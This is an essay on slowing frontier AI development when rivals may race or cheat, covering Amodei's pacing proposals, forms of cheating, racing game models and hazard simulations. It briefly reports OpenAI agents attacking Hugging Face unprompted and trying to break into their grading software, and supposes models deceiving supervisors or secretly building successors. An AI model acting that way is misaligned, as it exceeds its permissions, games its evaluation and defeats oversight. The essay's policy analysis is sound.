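# Slowing frontier AI when rivals may cheat

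## What slowing frontier AI means and what counts as cheating

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models. A company first trains a very large neural network on text, code and other data, a stage called pretraining. It then trains the network further to carry out tasks and behave as the company intends. All of this takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems.

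A company's or country's lead over another is the number of months since it first had the capability that the other has now. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, estimates that the gap between one US frontier company and the next seldom exceeds a few months, and that Chinese models seldom trail those companies by more than six months to a year. His estimate is reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of his views.

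Short leads matter more if AI starts to speed up its own development. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei explains that this comes in degrees. At the mild end, AI models have for years helped engineers filter data and run calculations more efficiently on their chips. At the far end, a model would build its successor, and that successor the next one, with no human taking part or understanding what happened. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

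In 2026, some executives, researchers and members of Congress argued for building frontier AI more slowly. The main objection is that if a laboratory or country slows down while a competitor races ahead, either openly or while falsely promising restraint, the competitor takes the lead and the dangerous system gets built anyway. The strength of this objection depends on what kinds of slowing and cheating people mean, and they use both terms loosely.

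### Ways to slow down

A government could limit the inputs to AI development, most obviously compute. A cap might apply to a single training run or to all the compute a company uses for AI research. Under a cap on single runs, the largest models grow more slowly, but researchers keep looking for methods that get more out of the same chips, and companies keep serving existing models to customers. A cap on research compute slows development more, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favour caps on research compute.

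Limits on using AI in AI research target the feedback loop. Amodei's version is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a markedly stronger new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Its researchers may keep working with help from older models, and the company may still sell the new one. Lifland's group ran this rule through its forecasting model, generously assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Lifland reports that the median delay was about two months for full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to five months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout. The ranges around these medians are wide, and the model simulates a process that nobody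 has yet observed.

A pause goes further than either. It halts capability research for a set time, though safety research may continue. Existing models stay in service, and construction of chips and data centres continues unless the terms forbid it, so a party that resumes after a year may have much more compute than before. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate an international deal, and resume only if China seems determined to race regardless. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have written a pause into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026), the bill would stop advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist and permanently ban AI that surpasses human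 intellectual capabilities.

Postponing one training run is a much smaller step than a pause. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably a model does what its makers intend). Research continued in the meantime. Lifland's group estimates that the postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Even if the true figure is three times as high, a six-week postponement would delay those capabilities by only about a week.

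A release delay holds a finished model back from the public while development continues. Anthropic did this with its Mythos model from February to June 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, recounts that Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up a significant part of its several-month lead. The delay costs revenue, but it keeps the model away from people who would misuse it and from rivals who would train their own models on its outputs (distillation). It need not slow development inside the company, because staff can use the withheld model to build the next one. A laboratory could therefore delay every release and still pursue recursive self-improvement at full speed.

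### Amodei's proposal

Amodei has set out one of the more detailed plans from inside the industry in two essays, starting with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of capabilities without halting training or technical progress, so that companies have time to make their models safe and outside evaluators can confirm that they have.

He gave two reasons for wanting this now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to break into the software that graded their performance. Little harm followed, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the internet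 with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Frontier companies admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, who check that the company keeps its safety commitments and who report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support.
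3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei regards the embedded evaluators as the means of verifying any promise about pace. According to The Indian Express, he pictured them with desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of internal risk staff. Anthropic committed to this step at once and OpenAI followed, but the blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has yet given the full access it promised.

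Amodei would begin with narrow agreements with China, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a duty to test powerful models before release. A mutual speed limit on recursive self-improvement might come later. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China and widen its lead over three to five years, which he says could give both sides more room to negotiate. He says American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese laboratories are free to advance, although Anthropic did slow down slightly on its own two months later.

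The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November and turned to legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, goes through its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government can block a release, and can also block training and internal use.
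3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit, perhaps the 60-to-90-day wait, prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

The fifth principle is the vaguest. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on compute. A qualified agency would set the thresholds and block any model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa su próximo modelo* points out that he names no values for them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can yet tell reliably how dangerous a given model might become. They fear that an agency judging models one by one would end up approving dangerous work. That seems to me less of a problem if regulators are too cautious than if they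 are lenient, but the difficulty of measurement is real, and Amodei's thresholds depend on solving it.

A cautious agency could reject any model whose dangers it cannot measure, while a lenient one would approve the same model.

Amodei is also an interested party. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq eleven days before the second essay, and he presents coordinated pacing as compatible with both the leading developers' commercial advantage and the American lead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that such rules let incumbents shut out new competitors. Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes much of the essay but distrusts Anthropic. According to Common Dreams, he complains that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would override certain state laws and narrow the government's power to block dangerous models. These concerns are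 a reason to judge the proposals by what a bill would require, though they don't make the proposals wrong.

### The employees' letter and the government's position

The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from a statement that employees of the leading laboratories published on 28 July 2026. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. CNN overstated this request by reporting the letter as a call to slow AI down. Someone who thinks that nobody should slow down yet could still sign it. Signing also did not commit a signatory's employer. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed,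 Mark Zuckerberg attacked the rival laboratories for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*.

President Trump has refused to slow American development. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes this to his view of AI leadership as a contest with China. At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies promised internal controls, teams to run them, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work, but they did not promise to slow down.

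At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI in any form (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). He then said he and President Xi of China both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports this remark alongside the Treasury secretary's insistence that America must stay ahead. The two presidents also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI, though no written statement from the talks included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI as experts warn of wider risks*).

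Most recently, on 3 December, officials and the companies set deadlines for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them as the end of 2026 for auditors and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any such bill.

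### Four kinds of cheating

Someone who warns that a rival will cheat may mean a rival that never promised to slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, which Freedom Bunker contrasts with Anthropic's delay. Google had signed the September accord, but the releases broke no promise because the accord doesn't limit how fast companies can move. The releases are also weak evidence of racing, since Anthropic released two models on 9 November. Racing without a promise can still hurt a competitor that holds back, and inspectors can't help because there is no commitment to check.

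A secret breach is cheating in the ordinary sense. Suppose a company accepts the 60-day wait and reports that its new model is doing no capabilities research, but from the tenth day the model writes training code for its successor. Or suppose a government declares three data centres to inspectors and trains its best model in a fourth. Tech Trenches notes that outsiders did not see the original start date of Anthropic's postponed training run or any independent record of the change. This shows how little an outsider could learn about a breach from the company's own announcements, though it is not evidence that one occurred.

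Other rivals will keep to the letter of a loosely worded rule. Amodei's waiting period covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might split one large improvement into ten small ones and claim that none qualifies. It might also label capabilities research as safety research, which the rule exempts. Zvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy a California law and using another in practice.

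A country can also race ahead without breaking an agreement, by lawfully withdrawing first. It could observe a cap on training runs for two years while building data centres and refining its methods, then give the required notice, leave, and start the largest run in history the next day. Voluntary measures are even easier to leave. According to Diario TI, Amodei calls Anthropic's current steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could drop them without breaking its word.

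### What restraint is supposed to protect

The objection about rivals tends to conflate two benefits. The competitive benefit is market share and revenue for a company, or a national lead for a state. The safety benefit is a lower risk of misuse, accident and loss of control. A laboratory can lose the first and still gain the second. If it spends two extra months testing a model and finds that the model deceives its supervisors, it has prevented an accident of its own even if a competitor gained two months on it. But if the competitor then releases something just as dangerous, much of the public's gain is lost.

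Amodei warns, in a line Stanton quotes, that a single company could endanger the public by defecting. That may well be right, and it is a good argument for binding everyone. But one company's defection would make the others' restraint useless only if the defector created all of the danger they had avoided, and did so before anyone could respond.

Which of the two benefits survive, and for how long, depends on how the leader slows down, who the rival is, and whether that rival races, conceals its work, exploits the wording of an agreement or withdraws from it. The answer may be quite different for a company three months ahead of a domestic competitor than for a country with a longer lead over a rival short of chips.

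## When racing pays and when restraint pays

The argument for racing has four premises: the rival will not slow down, a lead brings a large and lasting advantage, the rival's victory would be much worse than one's own, and the added danger from speed is smaller than the loss from coming second. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes his warning that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of cognitive work. Aschenbrenner thought any treaty would be unstable because each side would fear a breakout by the other, meaning a secret or sudden advance large enough to change who leads.

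### The premises of the racing argument

Advocates of racing can point to evidence that rivals will not slow down. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all economically relevant work) with more than $53 billion of investment. The American president also refuses to slow down.

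But a rival's plans depend partly on what it sees others do. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that a country may convince its rival to race by racing itself. They also argued that no true race was under way, since governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. That evidence dates from July 2025 and deserves less weight now.

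*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the warning about provoking a rival. The experiment paired 338 participants for a repeated game. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and a risky choice one and a half, but risky choices raised the chance that the winner would suffer a setback. Players were more likely to take the risk after their opponent had done so. They also seemed to take more risks when they were behind, though this result was only just significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The players were not governments, the setback hit only the player who had taken the risks, and the researchers looked for the pattern after their planned hypotheses had failed. The experiment therefore provides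 little more than a reason to doubt that a rival's choice is fixed.

The premise that the leader would gain a lasting advantage relies on recursive self-improvement, which might turn a three-month lead into a gap that no follower could close. The leader would then have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate the world completely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. A country at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Followers can also distil the leader's models or steal them, and AI companies cannot yet keep out the best-resourced state hackers. Better security would weaken this objection, and nobody knows how fast self-improvement would be, so the premise remains uncertain.

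The value of a lead also depends on what the lead is in. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that one country might have the best model while another has more robots, factories and drones. A cyber weapon that the other side can neither detect nor recover from would be worth a great deal, unlike a benchmark lead that vanishes with the next release.

If the advantage really would be decisive, though, a country about to lose the race has a strong motive to sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres before the leader wins. Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap* to argue that the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race also make racing extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. Advocates of racing who stress how much the winner gains should therefore expect the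 loser to fight harder.

Amodei defends the premise that a rival's victory would be much worse. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he says that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and that even if they escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard accepts that democracies need to keep up, but he thinks Amodei asserts rather than shows that a better model leads to military domination. He also questions the assumption that governments would still control AI powerful enough to override every other source of national strength. How much losing would hurt depends partly on preparation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to build up its resilience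 and defences against AI-enabled forces, whatever course the race takes. The premise is much weaker for a race between two American companies, since the loser would still live under the same government.

The best defence of moving fast, despite the danger, is that safety researchers need capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI progress also slows safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if developers move twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests are also of little use to a developer that would fall too far behind if it stopped when the results were bad. Some of the dangers are political, and a better model does not by itself produce a treaty or keep the losing side from starting a war.

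Advocates of racing also argue that if the rival is racing anyway, most of the danger already exists and one's own speed adds only a little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race regardless, but they think no real rival is like that. Their case against racing therefore depends heavily on being able to influence the other side.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

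In a small example that combines these premises, two powers each decide once, at the same time, whether to race or hold back. Each values winning alone at 1, an even outcome at 0.6, losing at 0.2, and a catastrophe, which hits both, at 0. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if neither races, 30% if one does, and 50% if both do.

If both hold back, each has a 95% chance of an even outcome, worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. If one races alone, it has a 70% chance of winning, worth 0.70, and its rival has the same 70% chance of surviving as the loser, worth 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If both race, each has a 50% chance of an even outcome, worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

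Racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Against a rival that holds back, it yields 0.70 instead of 0.57, and against a rival that races, it yields 0.30 instead of 0.14. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides race and get 0.30, although both would have preferred the 0.57 from mutual restraint.

Now raise the risk to 50% when one side races and 70% when both do:

| Outcome for one side | Risks of 5%, 30% and 50% | Risks of 5%, 50% and 70% |
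|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| It races alone | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| It holds back alone | 0.14 | 0.10 |

At the higher risks, a power does better by holding back if its rival holds back (0.57 versus 0.50), but still does better by racing if its rival races (0.18 versus 0.10). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, because neither side can do better by changing course alone.

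In this example, racing against a restrained rival stops being worthwhile once the risk from one racer passes 43%. At 43%, the racer has a 57% chance of winning, which is worth exactly as much as mutual restraint. This comparison does not depend on the value of losing, so fear of a rival's victory is a reason to race against someone who may be racing, but not to break an agreement that the rival is keeping.

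The 43% threshold is so high because the example treats catastrophe as only slightly worse than losing. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse will switch to restraint at a much lower risk. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* sets the value of nobody building superintelligence at zero and compares the good of winning with the harm of losing control. Restraint becomes the best reply to a rival's restraint at a risk of 10% if the harm is nine times the good, and at 1% if it is 99 times the good.

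Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, reach a similar division using a different model. In their model, one country always gets AGI first, even if both develop it cautiously. Suppose arriving first is worth 10, arriving second is worth 2, and a cautious country has a 30% chance of beating one that races. Racing alone then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, which is worth an extra 1.6. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm from reckless development is below 1.6, and in an assurance game if it is above. The value of second place matters in this model because one country comes second even when both are careful. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, likewise finds that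 adding cumulative existential risk to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

Countries will choose between racing and restraint more than once, which usually helps cooperation because each side can punish cheating later. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI weakens this effect because there are no later rounds once it arrives. In the repeated version of their model, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. This suggests that restraint would become harder to sustain as both sides came to believe that AGI was close, when restraint would also matter most.

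### What verification does in each game

In the prisoner's dilemma, proof from inspectors that the rival was holding back would not stop a self-interested power from racing, because racing would still yield 0.70, against 0.57 for mutual restraint. The agreement also needs a penalty, such as sanctions or the loss of something valuable, that makes racing alone worse by more than 0.13. Inspectors help by showing when to impose it. They also let the other side respond by racing too. If it starts soon enough, the cheater gets something closer to the 0.30 from mutual racing than the 0.70 it hoped for. Inspectors can deter cheating only if they would discover it before the cheater has won.

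Inspections alone can do much more in the assurance game, where each power wants to hold back if it is confident that the other will. With the payoffs above, restraint is the better choice if a power thinks there is at least a 53% chance that its rival is also holding back. Below that, racing is the better choice, even if both governments sincerely prefer a deal. Inspections can give them the confidence they lack, so a treaty in this game doesn't need punishments, though real governments might still want them in case a later leader has different preferences.

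How to respond to the objection that "they'll just cheat" depends on which of the two games the parties think they are in. The objection is a reason to find better inspectors in an assurance game, and in a prisoner's dilemma it is also a reason to penalize cheating heavily.

### Close rivals and the danger of knowing too much

Real developers can reduce safety by degrees instead of choosing between racing and restraint. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the team's safety level, so a level of 0.7 means a 30%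 chance of disaster.

How far teams cut safety depends on what they stand to gain. A higher maximum capability reduces the danger because skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. Lower enmity, a measure of how much each team minds another team's success, also reduces the danger. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while at 0 it doesn't care who wins.

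More information can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with full enmity and a maximum capability of 1, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The chance rises to 67% if each team knows only its own capability, or if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will cut safety to compensate, and a leader will do the same to stay ahead if it knows a strong rival is just behind. When both capabilities are known, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

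If enmity between two teams falls by half, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 56% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. Having no information is still safest, but full information is now safer than private information. Adding more teams generally raises the risk. With full enmity and no information, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

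This is sometimes a reason to keep capabilities secret, but it is a poor argument against inspections. The teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are, but they have no agreement to obey. When there is a limit, an inspector who confirms that a rival is obeying it gives the other side a reason to hold back. However, an inspector who reports on compliance may also reveal how close the race is. Checks that reveal little beyond whether a party has crossed a limit would reduce that danger.

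### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Armstrong and colleagues value a success at 1 and a disaster at 0, so a team can never lose more from a disaster than it would gain by winning. This limits how strongly fear of disaster can restrain a team. Roussel and colleagues remove this limit in their May 2026 preprint. In their model, two states choose between racing and a moratorium, defined as a temporary halt to make AI as safe as possible. A safe victory is worth 1, and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, so an advantage of 1 means that the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control of superintelligence can be any number, including one far above 1. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

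A contest function converts the states' relative strength into a chance of victory. If both make the same choice, the stronger state wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the technological uncertainty. When σ is small, even a modest lead makes the stronger state very likely to win. Racing against a state that has paused adds 0.15 to the racing state's effective lead. If σ is 0.1 and the states are equally strong, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

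For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with σ at 0.1, the authors' formulas give these results:

- If the catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, each state races whatever the other does.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. This is an assurance game again.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state does best to pause even if the other races.

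A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the upper threshold even more, to about 2.2, because neither state can then be confident that racing will win.

Unequal states can have opposite incentives. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader does best to pause whatever the follower does, but the follower does best to race, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". The follower would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused, so assuring it of the pause won't help. It needs some other reason to stop, such as a share of the benefits or a credible penalty.

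The model makes pausing look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes that a pause removes all risk of catastrophe and that a state that pauses can still win later. The states also choose only once, so neither can catch the other cheating and respond. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see AI as dangerous, citing polls, open letters and the international safety summits that began in 2023. But public concern affects the result only if it changes what governments do.

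Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use illustrative payoffs to move between the two games. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. The dangers of racing lower the value of mutual racing to 1, which leaves the dilemma in place. Doubts about a decisive advantage then lower the value of racing alone to 3. They say racing is no longer the dominant choice at this point. However, it still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would race.

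Restraint becomes the better reply to restraint only when the payoff for mutual restraint is raised to 5, on the grounds that cooperation would reduce the risks of AI and possibly of war. The numbers are meant to show only the order of preference, and the reasons behind them are sensible. But the case for restraint then depends on how much the parties gain from cooperating, and a government that expects the other side to cheat will not count on those gains.

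### When one side thinks the risk is small

In all these models, and in the simple example above, the parties share the same view of the danger. In *Racing to the precipice*, every team knows how each safety level affects the chance of disaster. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe as an objective fact that applies equally to both states. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and interpret it the same way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give both sides identical payoffs, though they acknowledge that governments act on what they perceive.

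If the two sides disagree about the risks, one optimist can be enough to start a race. Suppose a worried government believes the higher risks in the table and an optimistic one believes the lower risks. The optimist expects 0.70 from racing alone and 0.57 from mutual restraint, so it races. The worried government would gladly have held back, but it can see that the optimist will race, and it expects 0.18 from racing too and only 0.10 from holding back alone. It therefore races as well, even though it expects a 70% chance of catastrophe.

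Two governments that are worried about frontier AI will still race if each wrongly believes the other is unworried. To avoid this, Beijing and Washington each need evidence that the other is worried too, and an expensive precaution is more convincing evidence than a speech.

Even people who agree on the probability of disaster can disagree about whether to race. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. If racing alone carries a 10% risk, it is worth 0.90 in the simple example, far more than the 0.57 from mutual restraint, so someone with those payoffs would break an agreement to hold back. At the same 10% risk, someone who thinks catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good would keep the agreement as long as the rival did too.

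Talks and shared research might persuade an optimistic government that the danger is greater than it thought. Until then, an agreement has to work for a government that still sees an advantage in cheating. The worried government may need only proof that its rival is complying, while the optimistic one needs to expect that it would lose more by cheating than it could gain.

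## What extra time and human review can do for safety

Delaying a dangerous AI system only postpones the danger unless somebody uses the extra time to reduce it. Researchers can make the system safer, and supervisors can check the work that AI does on its successors. Governments can also take precautions outside the AI labs. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, from the Institute for Progress, gives the example of better security around biology labs in its introduction. But existing systems stay in use during a delay, so waiting can also add danger.

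### Danger from use and danger from progress

State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use. It grows with time, because people have more chances to misuse the system and the system has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of moving up to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It grows with the capability gained, however long the gain takes. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July is an example of state hazard. The agents were already trained and running, so halting the training of their successors would not have stopped them.

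Suppose a company takes ten months to advance through some range of capability. State hazard is 0.02 a month, and the advance itself adds a step hazard of 0.2, so the cumulative hazard is 0.4. A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), which here is 33%. If the company takes 20 months instead, the total state hazard doubles to 0.4 and the step hazard stays the same, so the cumulative hazard rises to 0.6 and the probability of catastrophe rises to 45%.

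Safety research can reverse this because it lowers both hazards. If the slower schedule let researchers halve them throughout, the total hazard would be 0.3, a 26% chance. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, writes the monthly hazard as (h + k × v) × e^(−S), where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, v is the speed of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge gained early also protects later systems, so it lowers the hazard in every month that follows.

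*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the benefit of waiting during an 18-month period, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. About three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. A month of safety research at the usual effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Waiting one month at the start therefore cuts about 0.11 from a cumulative hazard of 1.39, while the extra month itself adds only 0.002 because the first system is not very dangerous. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 72%.

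By the same formulas, shortly before month 16 waiting starts to add more danger than it removes. Moving the idle research compute into safety work delays that point by less than a month. A company that plans to pause when its models begin to look frightening may therefore pause too late.

This advice assumes that safety researchers keep learning at the same monthly rate while capability research, at full speed, becomes 28 times faster over the 18 months. If better AI assistants sped up safety research too, an early pause would help less, because researchers would be working without the best assistants. Gan acknowledges that later research may be more productive. Amodei thinks today's models have already made safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago, but nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

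### What the simulations assume

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a rival that starts six months behind and races at full speed. Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, the group judged that a government cap on each company's risk would cut the danger to about 40%. Gan treated that reduction as the result of a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research to match. The simulations can't be evidence that a year's pause works, because they assume it has a large benefit. They are more useful for comparing policies under the same assumptions.

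| Policy | Catastrophe risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe risk if the follower runs on to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

In simulation, a year's pause by the leader does little to reduce the risk if the leader spends it serving customers, though in that case the follower also overtakes the leader. If the leader spends the year on safety research, the risk falls to 29%. A mutual pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27%. A mutual pause is better mainly because it can last longer, since a leader pausing alone loses its lead after 12 months.

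In the middle column, Gan assumes that the first country to complete the 18-month stretch of capability ends the danger from both countries' systems, for example through some defensive intervention. The leader arrives with a lot of safety knowledge, and the follower never enters the most dangerous part of the range. The results in the last column are very different because the leader's arrival does not end the danger. The follower goes through the most dangerous part too, and its safety knowledge has grown at only half the leader's normal rate. The leader's caution has made its own system safer, but most of the remaining risk now comes from the follower.

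Anyone who relies on the 7% figure has to explain how the winner would make the loser's AI safe or stop it. The winner might share its safety methods, offer protection, or use force. Force would require something like the decisive advantage that makes countries afraid of coming second. If a pause is safe because the winner can control its rival's AI, then the rival's fear of losing seems reasonable.

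Sharing safety methods looks more promising. If the follower keeps developing its AI to completion, the risk is 94% even with a 12-month pause by the leader. The risk falls to 62% if the follower's own safety research is as productive as the leader's normally is, and to 47% if the follower instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A leader that pauses has good reason to publish what it learns about safety, even if its rival refuses to slow down.

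Many people would reject the 75% starting point. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. The results also change if the climb takes 36 months instead of 18. The best 12-month pause by the leader alone then leaves a 49% risk, and a 24-month mutual pause leaves 26%, even when the first to finish ends the danger.

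It is hard to promise both low risk and a short delay when no one knows how productive safety research will be. In Gan's scenario, the final system would be about 57 times as hazardous as a proposed monthly risk limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the hazard nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of the company's compute in safety research, so the work takes at least 17 months. A company that may finish no more than a year late has 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule can meet both the risk limit and the deadline. Extra chips help only to a limited extent, because multiplying the compute for safety research by 20 makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

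### How much human review slows things down

Under human supervision, an AI system might propose experiments, write the code and run the tests. A person would approve the research plan before the system got any chips, review changes to the training code, and look into unexpected results. A person would also decide whether the new model may help build the next one. A limit on full recursive self-improvement would stop a company from removing people from this process but still let it use a great deal of AI.

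Suppose a development cycle takes 100 days, of which people spend 20 on review. If AI does the other 80 days' work ten times faster, that work takes eight days and the whole cycle takes 28, making development 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 20 days of review would remain, so development could be at most five times as fast.

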